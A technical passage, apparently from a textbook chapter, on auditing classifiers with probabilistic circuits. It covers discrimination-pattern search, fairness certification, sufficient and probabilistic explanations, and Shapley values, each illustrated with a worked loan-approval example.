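Mutual information shows which variables depend on each other. It is 0 for independent variables and at most 1 bit for two yes/no variables. In the loan circuit it is 0.115 bits between group and approval, 0.112 between income and approval, and 0.044 between group and income. Group is about as informative about approval as income is, which might surprise a lender who thought that income drove its decisions. Since group and income are related, the examiner could also compute the mutual information between group and approval among applicants with the same income. It is 0.080 bits, so most of the dependence remains.

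Testing whether two yes/no variables are independent takes only a few marginals, which any smooth and decomposable circuit can compute. *Sum-product networks: A survey* (París, Sánchez-Cauce and Díez, 2020) notes that independencies are harder to read from a sum-product network than from a Bayesian network, so calculating them is more practical than inspecting the graph.

Aizpurua and colleagues measured dependence with the von Neumann entropy, a quantity from physics. They took high values (features 8, 12, 14 and 20) to mean that a feature depends strongly on the others, and values below 0.2 (features 2, 9 and 15) to mean that it is nearly independent. They also computed mutual information from these entropies. But the entropies depend on the numbers that the model squares to get probabilities, and squaring removes some information, such as signs. Suppose the four combinations of two yes/no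 features have values ½, ½, ½ and −½ before squaring. Each combination has a probability of ¼, so the features are independent, but each feature's von Neumann entropy is 1 bit, the maximum. A high value therefore does not prove that features are statistically dependent. Ordinary mutual information, computed from the model's marginals, would avoid this problem.

The examiner can also give the model part of a record and have it fill in the rest. Given only that the lender refused the loan, the most probable explanation is a low earner outside group 1. For an approved loan, it is the opposite. An expert can judge whether both are plausible typical cases. The examiner can also delete values from held-out records and check how well the model restores them. This tests the model's predictions of any variable from any others, whereas the usual accuracy figure covers only predictions of L.

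Software can automate some of this work. *Automatic Bayesian Density Analysis* (Vergari, Molina and colleagues, 2019) describes a program for people who know the subject of a dataset but are not experts in statistics. The program uses a sum-product network to model tables that mix continuous and discrete columns. It estimates missing values, flags anomalies, looks for dependencies between columns, and works out what type of data each column holds and which distributions suit it. The choice of distribution affects every later query. If an input node used a bell curve for income, the circuit would give some probability to negative incomes. The program is meant for exploring a dataset, though, and someone auditing a model already in use would have to query that model directly.

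### Discrimination patterns in the loan circuit

The link between group and approval deserves a closer look. The approval rate is 0.58 overall but 0.34 outside group 1. Among high earners it is 0.772, but among high earners outside group 1 it is 0.58. Choi, Farnadi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Fair Naive Bayes Classifiers by Discovering and Eliminating Discrimination Patterns*, give a general definition that covers both comparisons. Let d be the favourable decision, x the values of one or more sensitive features, such as race or sex, and y the values of any other features that are already known. The degree of discrimination is

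Δ(x, y) = P(d | x, y) − P(d | y).

It measures how much the probability of a favourable decision changes when a person with features y also discloses x. If the size of this change exceeds a chosen threshold δ, x and y form a discrimination pattern. A model with no such patterns is δ-fair. If G is the only sensitive feature, the loan circuit has six candidate patterns.

| Already known | Disclosed | Approval before | Approval after | Degree | Share of applicants |
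|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | G=0 | 0.58 | 0.34 | −0.24 | 40% |
| Nothing | G=1 | 0.58 | 0.74 | +0.16 | 60% |
| H=1 | G=0 | 0.772 | 0.58 | −0.192 | 14% |
| H=1 | G=1 | 0.772 | 0.847 | +0.075 | 36% |
| H=0 | G=0 | 0.388 | 0.211 | −0.177 | 26% |
| H=0 | G=1 | 0.388 | 0.58 | +0.192 | 24% |

With a threshold of 0.1, five of the six are discrimination patterns. The exception is high earners in group 1, even though the two groups' approval rates among high earners differ by 0.267. The degree compares a group with everyone who shares y, including the group itself. Group 1 makes up 72% of high earners, so their average is close to its own rate, and its degree is only 0.28 × 0.267 = 0.075. For the other 28%, the degree is −0.72 × 0.267 = −0.192, which is larger in magnitude because the group is smaller.

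In group 1, 74% of applicants get loans, compared with 34% of applicants outside it. If those outside had the same incomes as those in group 1, and the approval rate at each income stayed the same, 43% of them would get loans, so differences in income account for only part of the gap. Conditionals like these describe associations and do not establish that group membership caused any refusal.

The definition also covers decisions made with incomplete information, such as a half-completed application, which a probabilistic model can handle by summing out whatever is missing. Statistical parity, a common standard of fairness, compares approval rates when only the sensitive features are known, while some versions of individual fairness compare people whose features are all known. In an example from Choi, Farnadi and colleagues with one sensitive feature and two others, the degree can reach 0.225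 when only one of the other two is known. This exceeds a threshold of 0.2, but the model would appear fair if it were checked only with neither known, where the degree is at most 0.109, and with both known, where it is at most 0.167.

### Searching every combination

Checking all the candidates by hand soon becomes impossible. Each sensitive yes/no feature can be in five states: either value in x, either value in y, or unknown. Each other feature can be in three. At least one sensitive feature must be in x, so s sensitive and n other features give (5^s − 3^s) × 3^n candidates. This is 6 for one feature of each kind, and about 23 billion for 4 sensitive and 16 other features.

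Choi, Farnadi and colleagues search these candidates using branch and bound. The search starts with no known features and adds one value at a time to x or y, checking the degree at each step. It also calculates an upper bound on the degree that any further additions could produce. If that bound is no higher than the threshold, the search skips those additions. If the search finishes without finding a pattern, this proves that the model is δ-fair.

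Their limit applies to naive Bayes classifiers, which assume that features are independent of each other once the decision is known. Write α for P(x | d), β for P(x | not d) and γ for P(d | y). The degree is then

Δ = αγ / (αγ + β(1 − γ)) − γ.

In a naive Bayes model, α and β do not depend on y, so the other features affect the degree only through γ. The search can let γ take any value in its possible range and find the largest degree with a formula. If x can still grow, the independence assumption lets the search choose the most extreme value of each remaining sensitive feature separately.

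For example, a naive Bayes model that matched the loan table would have α = 0.136 / 0.58 = 0.234 and β = 0.264 / 0.42 = 0.629 for G=0. The degree then reaches its greatest magnitude, 0.242, when γ is about 0.62. For G=1, the greatest possible magnitude is 0.179. With a threshold of 0.25, the examiner could certify the model as fair from these two calculations, even if it had a hundred other non-sensitive features.

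Choi, Farnadi and colleagues tested the search on three datasets: COMPAS (repeat offending), Adult (income) and German (credit risk). They limited each run to 1,800 seconds. To find the single most discriminatory pattern in the German dataset, the search visited fewer than 2,000 of the 23 billion candidates, or about one in 13 million.

The pattern with the largest degree may cover too few people to be the most useful result. On COMPAS, the largest degree was 0.42, for white married women over 30 who were on probation and had pretrial status. This combination had a probability of only 0.02% under the model, or about 10 of the 48,834 people in the data. Choi, Farnadi and colleagues therefore also rank patterns by a divergence score, the smallest change to the model's distribution, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, that would bring a pattern within the threshold. The highest-scoring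 pattern was for married people over 30, with a degree of 0.19 and a probability of 3.33%.

In the loan table, lowering the degree for G=0 to 0.1 would mean approving another 9.3% of all applicants, all from outside group 1. For high earners outside group 1, the figure would be only 1.8%. The divergence score therefore ranks the first pattern higher, even though the two degrees are similar.

The search can also help train a fairer model. Choi, Farnadi and colleagues fitted a classifier, found its worst pattern, added a constraint to eliminate it and refitted the classifier, repeating this until no patterns remained. On COMPAS, the original classifier had 2,695 patterns at a threshold of 0.1, and three constraints eliminated them all. Accuracy fell from 88.0% to 87.9% on COMPAS and rose slightly on the other two datasets.

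### Certifying probabilistic circuits

The independence assumption makes this search fast, but it often does not hold. Even in the small loan table, 52.6% of approved applicants are high earners in group 1, while naive Bayes would give 50.9%. If a model fits the population poorly, its discrimination patterns may not match anything that happens to real applicants. *Certifying Fairness of Probabilistic Circuits* (Selvam, Van den Broeck and Choi, 2022) therefore extended the search to circuits, which can represent more dependencies.

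They needed a new bound on the degree, based on the highest and lowest probabilities of a favourable decision that further information could produce. Two facts simplify the calculation. First, a probability given partial information is an average over complete records, so the extremes occur at complete records. Second, the probability of a favourable decision rises with the ratio P(record | d) / P(record | not d), so maximizing one maximizes the other.

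A circuit whose root splits on the decision has one branch for each of these two distributions. If the branches are deterministic and compatible, a computer can find the largest ratio by working through pairs of nodes, one from each branch. At product nodes it multiplies the largest ratios of the matching parts, and at sum nodes it takes the largest ratio over all pairs of inputs. The running time grows at most with the square of the circuit's size. The 18-edge loan circuit has the required structure, but the 8-edge one does not.

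The resulting limit can be loose. For patterns that disclose G=0 in the loan circuit, the limit is 0.636, the difference between the highest approval probability for any applicant (0.847) and the lowest for an applicant outside group 1 (0.211). The largest actual degree is 0.24. The two extremes belong to applicants with different incomes, who could not both appear in one comparison.

The table shows how much of the search space each method visited to find the most discriminatory pattern at a threshold of 0.1. The candidate counts, calculated by assuming yes/no features, agree with the rounded figures that Choi, Farnadi and colleagues report.

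| Dataset | Records | Sensitive / other features | Candidates | Visited, naive Bayes | Visited, circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 48,834 | 4 / 3 | 14,688 | 1 in 122 | 1 in 2.7 |
| Adult | 32,561 | 4 / 9 | 10.7 million | 1 in 4,080 | 1 in 1.3 |
| German | 1,000 | 4 / 16 | 23.4 billion | 1 in 13 million | – |
| Income | 195,665 | 2 / 6 | – | – | 1 in 1.2 |

The circuit search skips far less, probably in large part because of the looser limit. On COMPAS, Selvam and colleagues found the top pattern in 24.4 seconds and the top 100 in 25.3 seconds, while checking every candidate took 40.2 seconds. The search did better when ranking patterns by divergence score on Adult, where it visited as few as one in 24 candidates. The circuits were small, with 89 to 291 nodes. Certification is therefore practical for a modest number of features, but these results give little reason to expect it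 to work with hundreds.

The more detailed definition revealed problems that common fairness measures missed. Selvam and colleagues trained circuits on COMPAS data that had been altered to reduce discrimination. One circuit had a statistical parity gap of only 0.019 and no measurable gap in equalized odds, which compares error rates between groups. It still had 659 discrimination patterns at a threshold of 0.05, with degrees as high as 0.225.

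Hundreds of patterns are too many to read one at a time, so Selvam and colleagues propose ways to summarize them. A pattern is minimal if adding further features always gives another pattern, but removing any feature never does (at least one sensitive feature must stay in x). In the loan circuit, G=0 with nothing else known is minimal at a threshold of 0.1, because it remains a pattern whatever the applicant's income. A pattern is maximal if it leaves some feature unknown and disclosing any further features never gives another pattern. At a threshold of 0.2, the same pattern is maximal, because disclosing either income brings the degree below 0.2.

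One circuit trained on COMPAS had 1,164 patterns at a threshold of 0.1. Its only minimal pattern, for unmarried people at a low-to-medium supervision level, represented 512 of them. An examiner could also look at the circuit's 28 Pareto optimal patterns, which no other pattern equals or exceeds in both degree and probability.

Random sampling finds patterns faster than the exact search, but it cannot certify that none exist. The sampler builds a combination one value at a time and favours values that give a large degree. In three seconds on COMPAS, it found 751 patterns above 0.05, while the exact search found 347. It also found 27 of the 38 Pareto optimal patterns. On Adult, with 600 seconds for each method, it found about three times as many patterns as the exact search.

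### Knowing what to ask

Exact answers may be useless to someone who doesn't know which questions to ask. A doctor would have found the pneumonia model's problem only by thinking to ask about asthma. Systematic search removes part of this difficulty. It can find a problem affecting unmarried people at a particular supervision level without anyone suspecting it first, and a completed search covers combinations that no examiner would have the patience to try.

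People still have to choose which features are sensitive, how to divide continuous features into categories, what threshold to use, and which measure to apply. A fall in approval from 0.80 to 0.70 has the same degree as a fall from 0.15 to 0.05, although the second applicant has lost two thirds of their chance of approval. Selvam and colleagues show that a similar search can use ratios instead.

Features outside the model are a more serious gap. Sidheekh and Natarajan (2024), in *Building Expressive and Tractable Probabilistic Generative Models*, mention that fair decisions might require summing out sensitive variables. Suppose the lender sums out G and approves applicants at the rates for their income, 0.772 or 0.388. The new model has no sensitive feature, so a search for discrimination patterns cannot find any. But because incomes differ between the groups, 61.8% of group 1 would get loans,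 compared with 52.2% of other applicants. To discover this, the examiner would need a model that still includes G.

A certificate also applies only to the distribution that the search examined. Choi, Farnadi and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees of fairness between groups hold for a real population only if the naive Bayes assumption does. A more expressive circuit may match the population more closely, but searching the circuit cannot show how closely. The examiner has to check that by comparing the circuit with data, preferably records from the people the lender will make decisions about.

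## Finding the features that are enough for a prediction

Checks on a whole model do not explain why the lender accepted or refused a particular applicant. Suppose the lender approves anyone whose probability of approval under the loan circuit is at least 0.6. An applicant in group 1 with a high income has a probability of 0.847, so they get the loan. One way to explain this decision is to find a few facts about the applicant that would have been enough on their own to produce it.

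### Changing the input and watching the output

Two popular methods, LIME (2016) and Anchors (2018), both by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, treat the classifier as a black box. They make many altered copies of the input and record the classifier's output on each. LIME fits a simple linear model to these outputs, giving more weight to copies close to the original, and reports how strongly each feature influenced the decision and in which direction. Anchors looks for a small set of feature values that preserves the decision in nearly all (for example, 95%) of the altered copies.

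These methods work on any classifier, but Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021) point out in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* that the altered copies usually follow a different distribution from the data. Some are very improbable, and some are impossible, such as a 19-year-old who has held the same job for 30 years. No such people appeared in the training data, so the classifier's output for them may be arbitrary, and an explanation based on it may be wrong about real applicants. Wang and colleagues also cite work in which adversaries fooled both LIME and SHAP, a similar method that uses Shapley values.

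The choice of distribution matters even in the loan example, where every combination is possible. Only high earners in group 1 reach the threshold of 0.6. If a method keeps the applicant's high income and picks the group by coin flip, half of the copies get the loan. Keeping the group and picking income by coin flip also gives half, so the two features look equally good. But under the circuit's distribution, 72% of high earners are in group 1, while only 60% of group 1 have high incomes, so income is the better explanation for this population.

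### Logical sufficient reasons

We can avoid choosing a distribution by requiring the decision to hold for all values of the other features. Let x be the full record, C(x) the decision, and z the part of x that serves as the explanation. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) calls z a sufficient reason if C(z, m) = C(x) for every assignment m of values to the remaining features, and no smaller part of z has this property.

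The approved applicant has only one sufficient reason, group and income together, because changing either one lowers the probability to 0.58. If the threshold were 0.5, G=1 and H=1 would each be a sufficient reason on its own. Joining all of a decision's sufficient reasons with "or" gives what Darwiche and Hirth call the complete reason.

They also use sufficient reasons to detect bias. They call a decision biased if changing only protected features could reverse it, and they prove that this happens exactly when every sufficient reason for the decision contains a protected feature. If G is protected and the threshold is 0.6, the applicant's approval is biased. The refusal of a low earner outside group 1 is not biased, because it has two sufficient reasons, G=0 and H=0, and low income alone is enough for refusal. However, because G=0 is also a sufficient reason, the classifier must make a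 biased decision about someone else.

A decision can have exponentially many sufficient reasons, but Darwiche and Hirth can compute the complete reason in time linear in the size of a suitable Boolean circuit, a logical relative of the probabilistic circuit. The inputs of each AND gate share no variables, and each OR gate has two options, one where some variable is true and one where it is false. Their program adds a third option to each OR gate for inputs that satisfy the rest of both options, whatever the variable's value. It then deletes every option that requires a value the applicant does not have.

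With a threshold of 0.5, for example, the loan decision is "G=1, or G=0 and H=1", and the third option is "H=1". For an applicant with G=1 and H=1, the program deletes the option that requires G=0. This leaves the complete reason, "G=1 or H=1". Without the third option, the program would have missed the reason H=1.

Building the circuit can be the slow part. Shih, Choi and Darwiche prove in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) that it is NP-hard to convert a naive Bayes classifier into an ordered binary decision diagram, one kind of suitable circuit.

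Logical sufficient reasons can also be very long, because they must rule out every exception. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) describes a classifier with 1,000 yes/no features. The first feature is worth 1,000 points, each of the others is worth 1, and the classifier accepts any total of at least 1,250. If an input has all 1,000 features, every sufficient reason contains the first feature and 250 others. But if coin flips decided the other 999 features, the classifier would accept an input that has the first feature with a probability above 0.999999.

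*Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) offers a partial remedy by leaving the classifier's output undefined for impossible combinations of feature values, so that a reason doesn't have to cover them. But a combination that is possible but extremely rare can still force extra features into the explanation.

### Same-decision probability and expected prediction

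Allowing rare exceptions requires a distribution over the features, which a circuit can provide. The same-decision probability is the probability that the decision would stay the same once the unknown features were seen:

SDP(z) = Σ_m P(m | z) · [C(z, m) = C(x)].

The square bracket equals 1 if the two decisions agree and 0 if they do not. The expected prediction instead averages the classifier's output, f:

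EP(z) = Σ_m P(m | z) · f(z, m).

If we know only that the applicant has a high income, there is a 72% chance that they are in group 1, which gives an output of 0.847, and a 28% chance that they are not, which gives 0.58. The expected prediction is 0.72 × 0.847 + 0.28 × 0.58 = 0.772. The same-decision probability is 0.72, because the applicant would get the loan only if they are in group 1.

| Known about the applicant | Expected prediction | Same-decision probability | Lower bound |
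|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.58 | 0.36 | – |
| G=1 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.568 |
| H=1 | 0.772 | 0.72 | 0.697 |
| G=1 and H=1 | 0.847 | 1 | 1 |

The same-decision probability does not measure how close an output is to the threshold. The output for high earners outside group 1 is only 0.02 below it. If the lender lowered the threshold to 0.55, the same-decision probability for H=1 would rise from 0.72 to 1, but the expected prediction would still be 0.772. Wang and colleagues prefer the expected prediction partly because a doctor cares whether the probability of cancer is just above a threshold or 0.99.

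The expected prediction can mislead in a different way. Suppose the model outputs 1 for 20% of the possible completions of a record and 0.57 for the rest. The expected prediction is 0.656, which is above the threshold of 0.6, but the lender would refuse the applicant in 80% of the completions.

Wang and colleagues derive a lower bound that limits this problem. Let T be the threshold and U the highest output that any completion of z could have. Completions below the threshold contribute less than T to the average, and the others contribute at most U, so EP is at most T(1 − SDP) + U·SDP. Rearranging gives

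SDP ≥ (EP − T) / (U − T).

For H=1, the bound is (0.772 − 0.6) / (0.8467 − 0.6) = 0.697, slightly below the true value of 0.72. It is close because the refused applicants have outputs just under the threshold. If the lender did not know the highest output and used U=1, the bound would be only 0.43.

### Why the threshold makes the calculation hard

When the classifier and the feature distribution come from the same circuit, f(z, m) is P(L=1 | z, m). Averaging this over the unknown features m gives P(L=1 | z), so the expected prediction requires only two marginals, however many features are unknown.

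The same-decision probability has no such shortcut in general, because it requires adding up the probabilities of only those completions that pass the threshold. Even a naive Bayes classifier has this difficulty. Each feature adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of approval to the probability of refusal. Whether a completion passes depends on the total, so one cannot check the features separately.

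A proof in *A Tractable Inference Perspective of Offline RL* (2023) shows that computing this kind of sum is NP-hard by reduction from number partitioning, the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers, such as 3, 2 and 1, can be divided into two groups with equal totals. The proof uses a naive Bayes classifier with one yes/no feature for each number. A feature raises the log-odds by its number if it is 1 and lowers them by the same amount if it is 0, so a total of exactly zero corresponds to an equal division. With both classes equally likely, positive and negative totals are equally probable by symmetry. The probability of a total of at least zero is therefore above one half if an equal division exists and exactly one half if it does not. A fast, exact method for computing this probability would solve number partitioning.

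This hardness depends on numbers with many digits. *On Computing Relevant Features for Explaining NBCs* (2022) gives an algorithm that counts the inputs a naive Bayes classifier assigns to a class. The algorithm is fast if one rounds the classifier's parameters to a few decimal places, but it counts all inputs equally, however rare they are in the data. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) reports experiments with a similar method. On two chess datasets, logical explanations had 12 features on average, more than most people can keep in mind. Allowing the decision to change in up to 5% of cases gave much more manageable explanations.

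For Bayesian networks in general, computing the same-decision probability is PP^PP-hard, roughly as hard as a counting problem with another counting problem nested inside it. *Tractable Boolean and Arithmetic Circuits* (Darwiche, 2022) describes circuits with enough structure to solve the standard PP^PP problem in linear time. As with marginal MAP, whoever builds the circuit has to know in advance how the query will divide the variables, and the circuit may be very large.

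### Other classifiers with exact expected predictions

Most lenders would want to explain a classifier they already use, not one taken from a circuit. Khosravi and colleagues found several kinds of classifier whose expected predictions are still tractable when the feature distribution comes from a separate model.

Decision trees are the simplest case. Each leaf corresponds to particular values of some features, so a circuit can compute the conditional probability of reaching it. The expected prediction is the sum of each leaf's output multiplied by its probability.

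For logistic regression, Khosravi and colleagues use a naive Bayes distribution that conforms to the classifier, meaning its class probabilities match the regression's outputs. *On Tractable Computation of Expected Predictions* (2019) gives a third method, for classifiers and regression models that are themselves circuits. The circuit that makes the predictions must be deterministic and compatible with the circuit that represents the distribution. The algorithm works through pairs of nodes, much as when multiplying two circuits.

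Forests of decision trees usually add up their trees' outputs to get log-odds. The expected log-odds are then the sum of each tree's expected output, which a circuit can compute exactly. Converting the expected log-odds into a probability does not give the expected probability, because the conversion is not linear. For the loan applicant with a known high income, the conversion would give 0.789, while the expected probability is 0.772.

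### Searching for a short explanation

Computing the expected prediction for one set of features is easy, but someone still has to choose the set. For an approved applicant, Wang and colleagues look for the set of at most k of the applicant's feature values with the highest expected prediction. If several sets tie, they choose the one most probable under the circuit, since it describes the most people.

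The search starts with an empty set and tries adding each feature in turn. It keeps the b sets with the highest expected predictions, tries adding each remaining feature to each of them, and again keeps the best b. After k rounds, it returns the best set found at any stage. With n features, this takes at most about n × k × b evaluations. If k is 1, the search returns high income as the explanation for the loan applicant's approval, because its expected prediction of 0.772 is higher than 0.74.

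This procedure, called beam search, can miss the best set even though each expected prediction it uses is exact. If two features matter only in combination, the search may discard both in the first round because neither looks useful enough on its own.

The objective also favours facts that support the decision and leaves out those that count against it. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the model outputs 0.58 for a high earner outside group 1, who therefore gets a loan. The best explanation is the high income alone, with an expected prediction of 0.772, even if k allows two features. An applicant who saw only this explanation could easily think the model was more confident than it was.

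Wang and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using a forest of six trees to distinguish 3s from 5s. They learned a circuit with 15,640 edges to model the pixels. Their explanations mostly used pixels in the upper part of the image, where the two digits differ. These included black pixels where the other digit would have a stroke, so the absence of a line could be part of the explanation.

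They also used the Adult income dataset, reduced to 11 features so that they could find the shortest logical explanations by trying every set of features. The table shows average results. In the "same size" row, they limited each explanation to the number of features Anchors had used for that input.

| Method | Digits: same-decision probability | Adult: same-decision probability | Adult: features used |
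|---|---|---|---|
| Logical explanation | – | 1 | 4.30 |
| Anchors | 0.66 | 0.98 | 2.02 |
| Beam search, same size | 0.86 | 0.97 | 2.17 |
| Beam search, at most 1 feature | – | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Beam search, at most 2 features | – | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Beam search, at most 10 features | 0.99 | – | – |

On the digits, the target for Anchors was 0.95, but it reached only 0.66. Wang and colleagues estimated this by drawing 10,000 samples from the circuit for each explanation, because the exact same-decision probability was intractable. Their own method had an advantage in this test because it used the same circuit to choose its explanations. The result shows that Anchors' altered images differ from the circuit's samples, but not how closely those samples resemble real handwriting.

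On Adult, Anchors did about as well as beam search. The clearer finding is that logical explanations, which guarantee the prediction, needed 39% of the features on average, while two features (18%) were enough for a same-decision probability of 0.95.

Beam search took 45 seconds per image to find explanations of the same size as those from Anchors, which took 454 seconds. For explanations with up to 30 pixels, beam search took 347 seconds. These times are for runs on 16 processor threads. The search optimized exact expected log-odds, but Wang and colleagues reported approximate expected probabilities.

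### How hard different models are to explain

A contrastive reason is a set of features that could reverse the decision if their values were different, rather than a set that was enough for the decision. With a threshold of 0.6, the approved applicant has two minimal contrastive reasons, group and income, because changing either one would lead to a refusal.

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló and colleagues compare how hard it is to find a set of features that is enough for a prediction in three kinds of model with yes/no features. A perceptron is a linear classifier that adds up weighted features and applies a threshold. The class Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that would be in NP if a computer could solve NP problems instantly, and most researchers believe it is strictly larger than NP.

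| Question about one decision | Decision tree | Perceptron | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses it? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this set of features sufficient? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| How many completions are positive? | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

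Neural networks are the hardest to explain, or tied for the hardest, in every row. Trees are easier to explain than perceptrons in one comparison and harder in another, so neither is easier overall. Counting completions amounts to computing a same-decision probability when all combinations of the unknown features are equally likely. Perceptrons allow a fast approximation of this count, but neural networks do not under standard assumptions.

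For perceptrons, one can find the smallest sufficient reason for a decision by sorting the features by how much they support it and taking them in that order until they guarantee it. Trees have no such order, because the usefulness of one feature can depend on the values of others. A person can read a reason for a tree's decision off a single path, but that reason may be much longer than necessary, and finding the shortest one is NP-hard.

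Allowing exceptions makes explanations shorter but can make them harder to find. For a decision tree, a polynomial-time algorithm can find a logical sufficient reason from which nothing can be removed. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues prove in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) that no polynomial-time algorithm can do the same for probabilistic reasons unless P = NP. This holds even when all inputs are equally likely, a case in which every same-decision probability is easy to compute.

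Finding sufficient features is difficult because learning a true fact can lower the same-decision probability. With a threshold of 0.6, the lender refuses a low earner in group 1. If nothing is known about this applicant, the probability of refusal is 0.64. Learning that they are in group 1 lowers it to 0.40, because most people in that group have high incomes.

A program that removes one feature at a time can stop too early. Suppose a rule approves everyone whose answers to two yes/no questions agree, and 10% of people answer yes to each question, independently. For someone who answered yes twice, the probability of approval is 0.82 if neither answer is known, 0.10 if one is known, and 1 if both are. If the features in an explanation must make the probability of approval at least 0.8, the program cannot remove either answer alone, so it returns both. But no features are needed, because the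 probability is already 0.82 when neither answer is known.

For linear models, Subercaseaux and colleagues make the problem tractable by letting the required probability vary slightly. Their algorithm sorts the features by how much they support the decision, estimates same-decision probabilities by sampling, and finds how many of the top features are needed. It is efficient in theory, but they concede that it already takes a lot of computation with 500 features and fairly modest accuracy. It also assumes that every unknown feature is equally likely to take either of its two values, which is true of few real features.

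Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, treat all these problems as a search for the smallest set of features whose score reaches a threshold. The score can measure sufficiency or contrast, for one input or averaged over the population. They prove that the averaged scores never fall when a feature is added. In the example of the two questions, the average same-decision probability is 0.705 with neither answer known, 0.82 with one and 1 with both. Removing features one at a time, as long as the averaged score still reaches the threshold, therefore always ends with a set from which nothing more can be removed.

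This leads to polynomial-time algorithms for explaining a model's behaviour across a population. They work for decision trees when the average score is easy to compute, and for any classifier, including a neural network, when a fixed dataset is used as the distribution. Even with such a dataset, finding a minimal probabilistic reason for a single decision remains NP-hard for neural networks and forests. If the features are also independent, an efficient algorithm can find a contrastive set for the population that exceeds the smallest one by at most a factor logarithmic in the dataset's size. For a single decision, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any such limit unless P = NP.

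A lender could use the population version to learn which features usually determine its decisions, but explaining why it refused a particular applicant still requires solving the harder problem.

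## Dividing a prediction among features with Shapley values

A set of sufficient features does not show how much each feature contributed to a prediction. The approved applicant in group 1 with a high income has an approval probability of 0.847, compared with an average of 0.58 over all applicants. The lender could divide the difference of 0.267 between group and income using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In 2017 Lundberg and Lee used Shapley values to unify several explanation methods under the name SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), now one of the most popular ways to explain predictions.

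### Revealing features in every order

Suppose someone learns the applicant's features one at a time and updates the expected prediction after each. If they learn group first, the prediction rises from 0.58 to 0.74 and then to 0.847, so group adds 0.16 and income adds 0.107. If they learn income first, income adds 0.192 and group adds only 0.075. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all orders, which is 0.117 for group and 0.149 for income.

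In general, a value function v gives the prediction v(S) for someone who knows only the features in a set S. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every set S that does not contain i. The fraction is the share of orders in which the features in S, and no others, come before i. The contributions always add up to the full prediction minus the starting value, v(∅).

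The formula does not specify how to fill in the features missing from S. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three common choices. Conditional SHAP, used above, draws the missing features from their distribution given the known ones. Interventional SHAP draws them from the whole population, regardless of the known values. Baseline SHAP copies them from one fixed reference record. For an applicant with a high income, conditional SHAP gives group 1 a probability of 72%, its share of high earners, while interventional SHAP uses 60%, its share of all applicants.

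| Missing features | v(∅) | v(G=1) | v(H=1) | Full prediction | Contribution of G | Contribution of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.772 | 0.847 | 0.117 | 0.149 |
| Interventional | 0.58 | 0.713 | 0.74 | 0.847 | 0.120 | 0.147 |
| G and H drawn independently | 0.586 | 0.713 | 0.74 | 0.847 | 0.117 | 0.144 |
| Baseline, with reference G=0, H=0 | 0.211 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.847 | 0.318 | 0.318 |

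The third row shows a common simplification that treats all features as independent. This makes mixed combinations, such as a low earner in group 1, more common than they are, so the starting value changes from 0.58 to 0.586. If group and income were independent, the first three rows would be identical.

Conditional and interventional contributions are close in this example, but they mean different things. If the lender sums out group and uses only the approval rate for each income, interventional SHAP gives group a contribution of 0, because changing G does not change the output. Conditional SHAP still gives it 0.019, because learning that someone is in group 1 makes a high income more likely. An applicant therefore needs the interventional version to find out whether the rule uses group, and the conditional version to find out what group reveals about the decision. Popular programs such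 as KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP typically compute interventional values, so, like LIME and Anchors, they may run the classifier on impossible combinations.

### Easy terms, too many subsets

When the classifier comes from a circuit, each conditional term v(S) is an expected prediction that can be computed from only two marginals. But n features have 2^n subsets, each with its own term, so tractable marginals alone do not make Shapley values tractable.

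A sum with exponentially many terms can still be easy to compute. A marginal adds up exponentially many rows of the joint probability table, yet a circuit computes it in one pass. Computing Shapley values efficiently would require a similar shortcut for the sum over subsets.

*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proves that when features are independent, a polynomial-time method for computing any model's average output gives a polynomial-time method for computing its Shapley values, and vice versa. Getting the average from the Shapley values is simple. They add up to the prediction minus the average output, so subtracting their sum from the prediction gives the average.

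The other direction relies on the fact that the weights in the Shapley formula depend only on the size of S. A program therefore needs only V_k, the total of v(S) over all sets of size k, for each k. To find these totals, it fixes each feature at the applicant's value with probability z/(1+z) and otherwise draws it from the population. If a feature matched the applicant's value with probability p before, it now does so with probability (p+z)/(1+z). The features are still independent, so the new average output E_z is a quantity that the program can compute, and with n features

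(1+z)^n · E_z = V_0 + V_1·z + V_2·z² + … + V_n·z^n.

Repeating this for n+1 values of z gives n+1 linear equations, which are enough to find all the totals.

In the loan example, finding the contribution of G starts with setting G to 1, which leaves H as the only other feature. With z=1, the probability of a high income rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and the average output is 0.78. With z=3, the probability is 0.875 and the average output is 0.8133. These averages give the equations V_0 + V_1 = 1.56 and V_0 + 3V_1 = 3.2533, so V_0 is 0.7133 and V_1 is 0.8467. The same steps with G set to 0 give 0.3954 for V_0 and 0.58 for V_1. Changing G from 0 to 1 therefore raises the two values by an average of 0.292. Multiplying this by the 40% chance that a random applicant is outside group 1 gives 0.117, as in the table. With 20 features, this method needs 40 averages for each feature instead of about a million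 terms.

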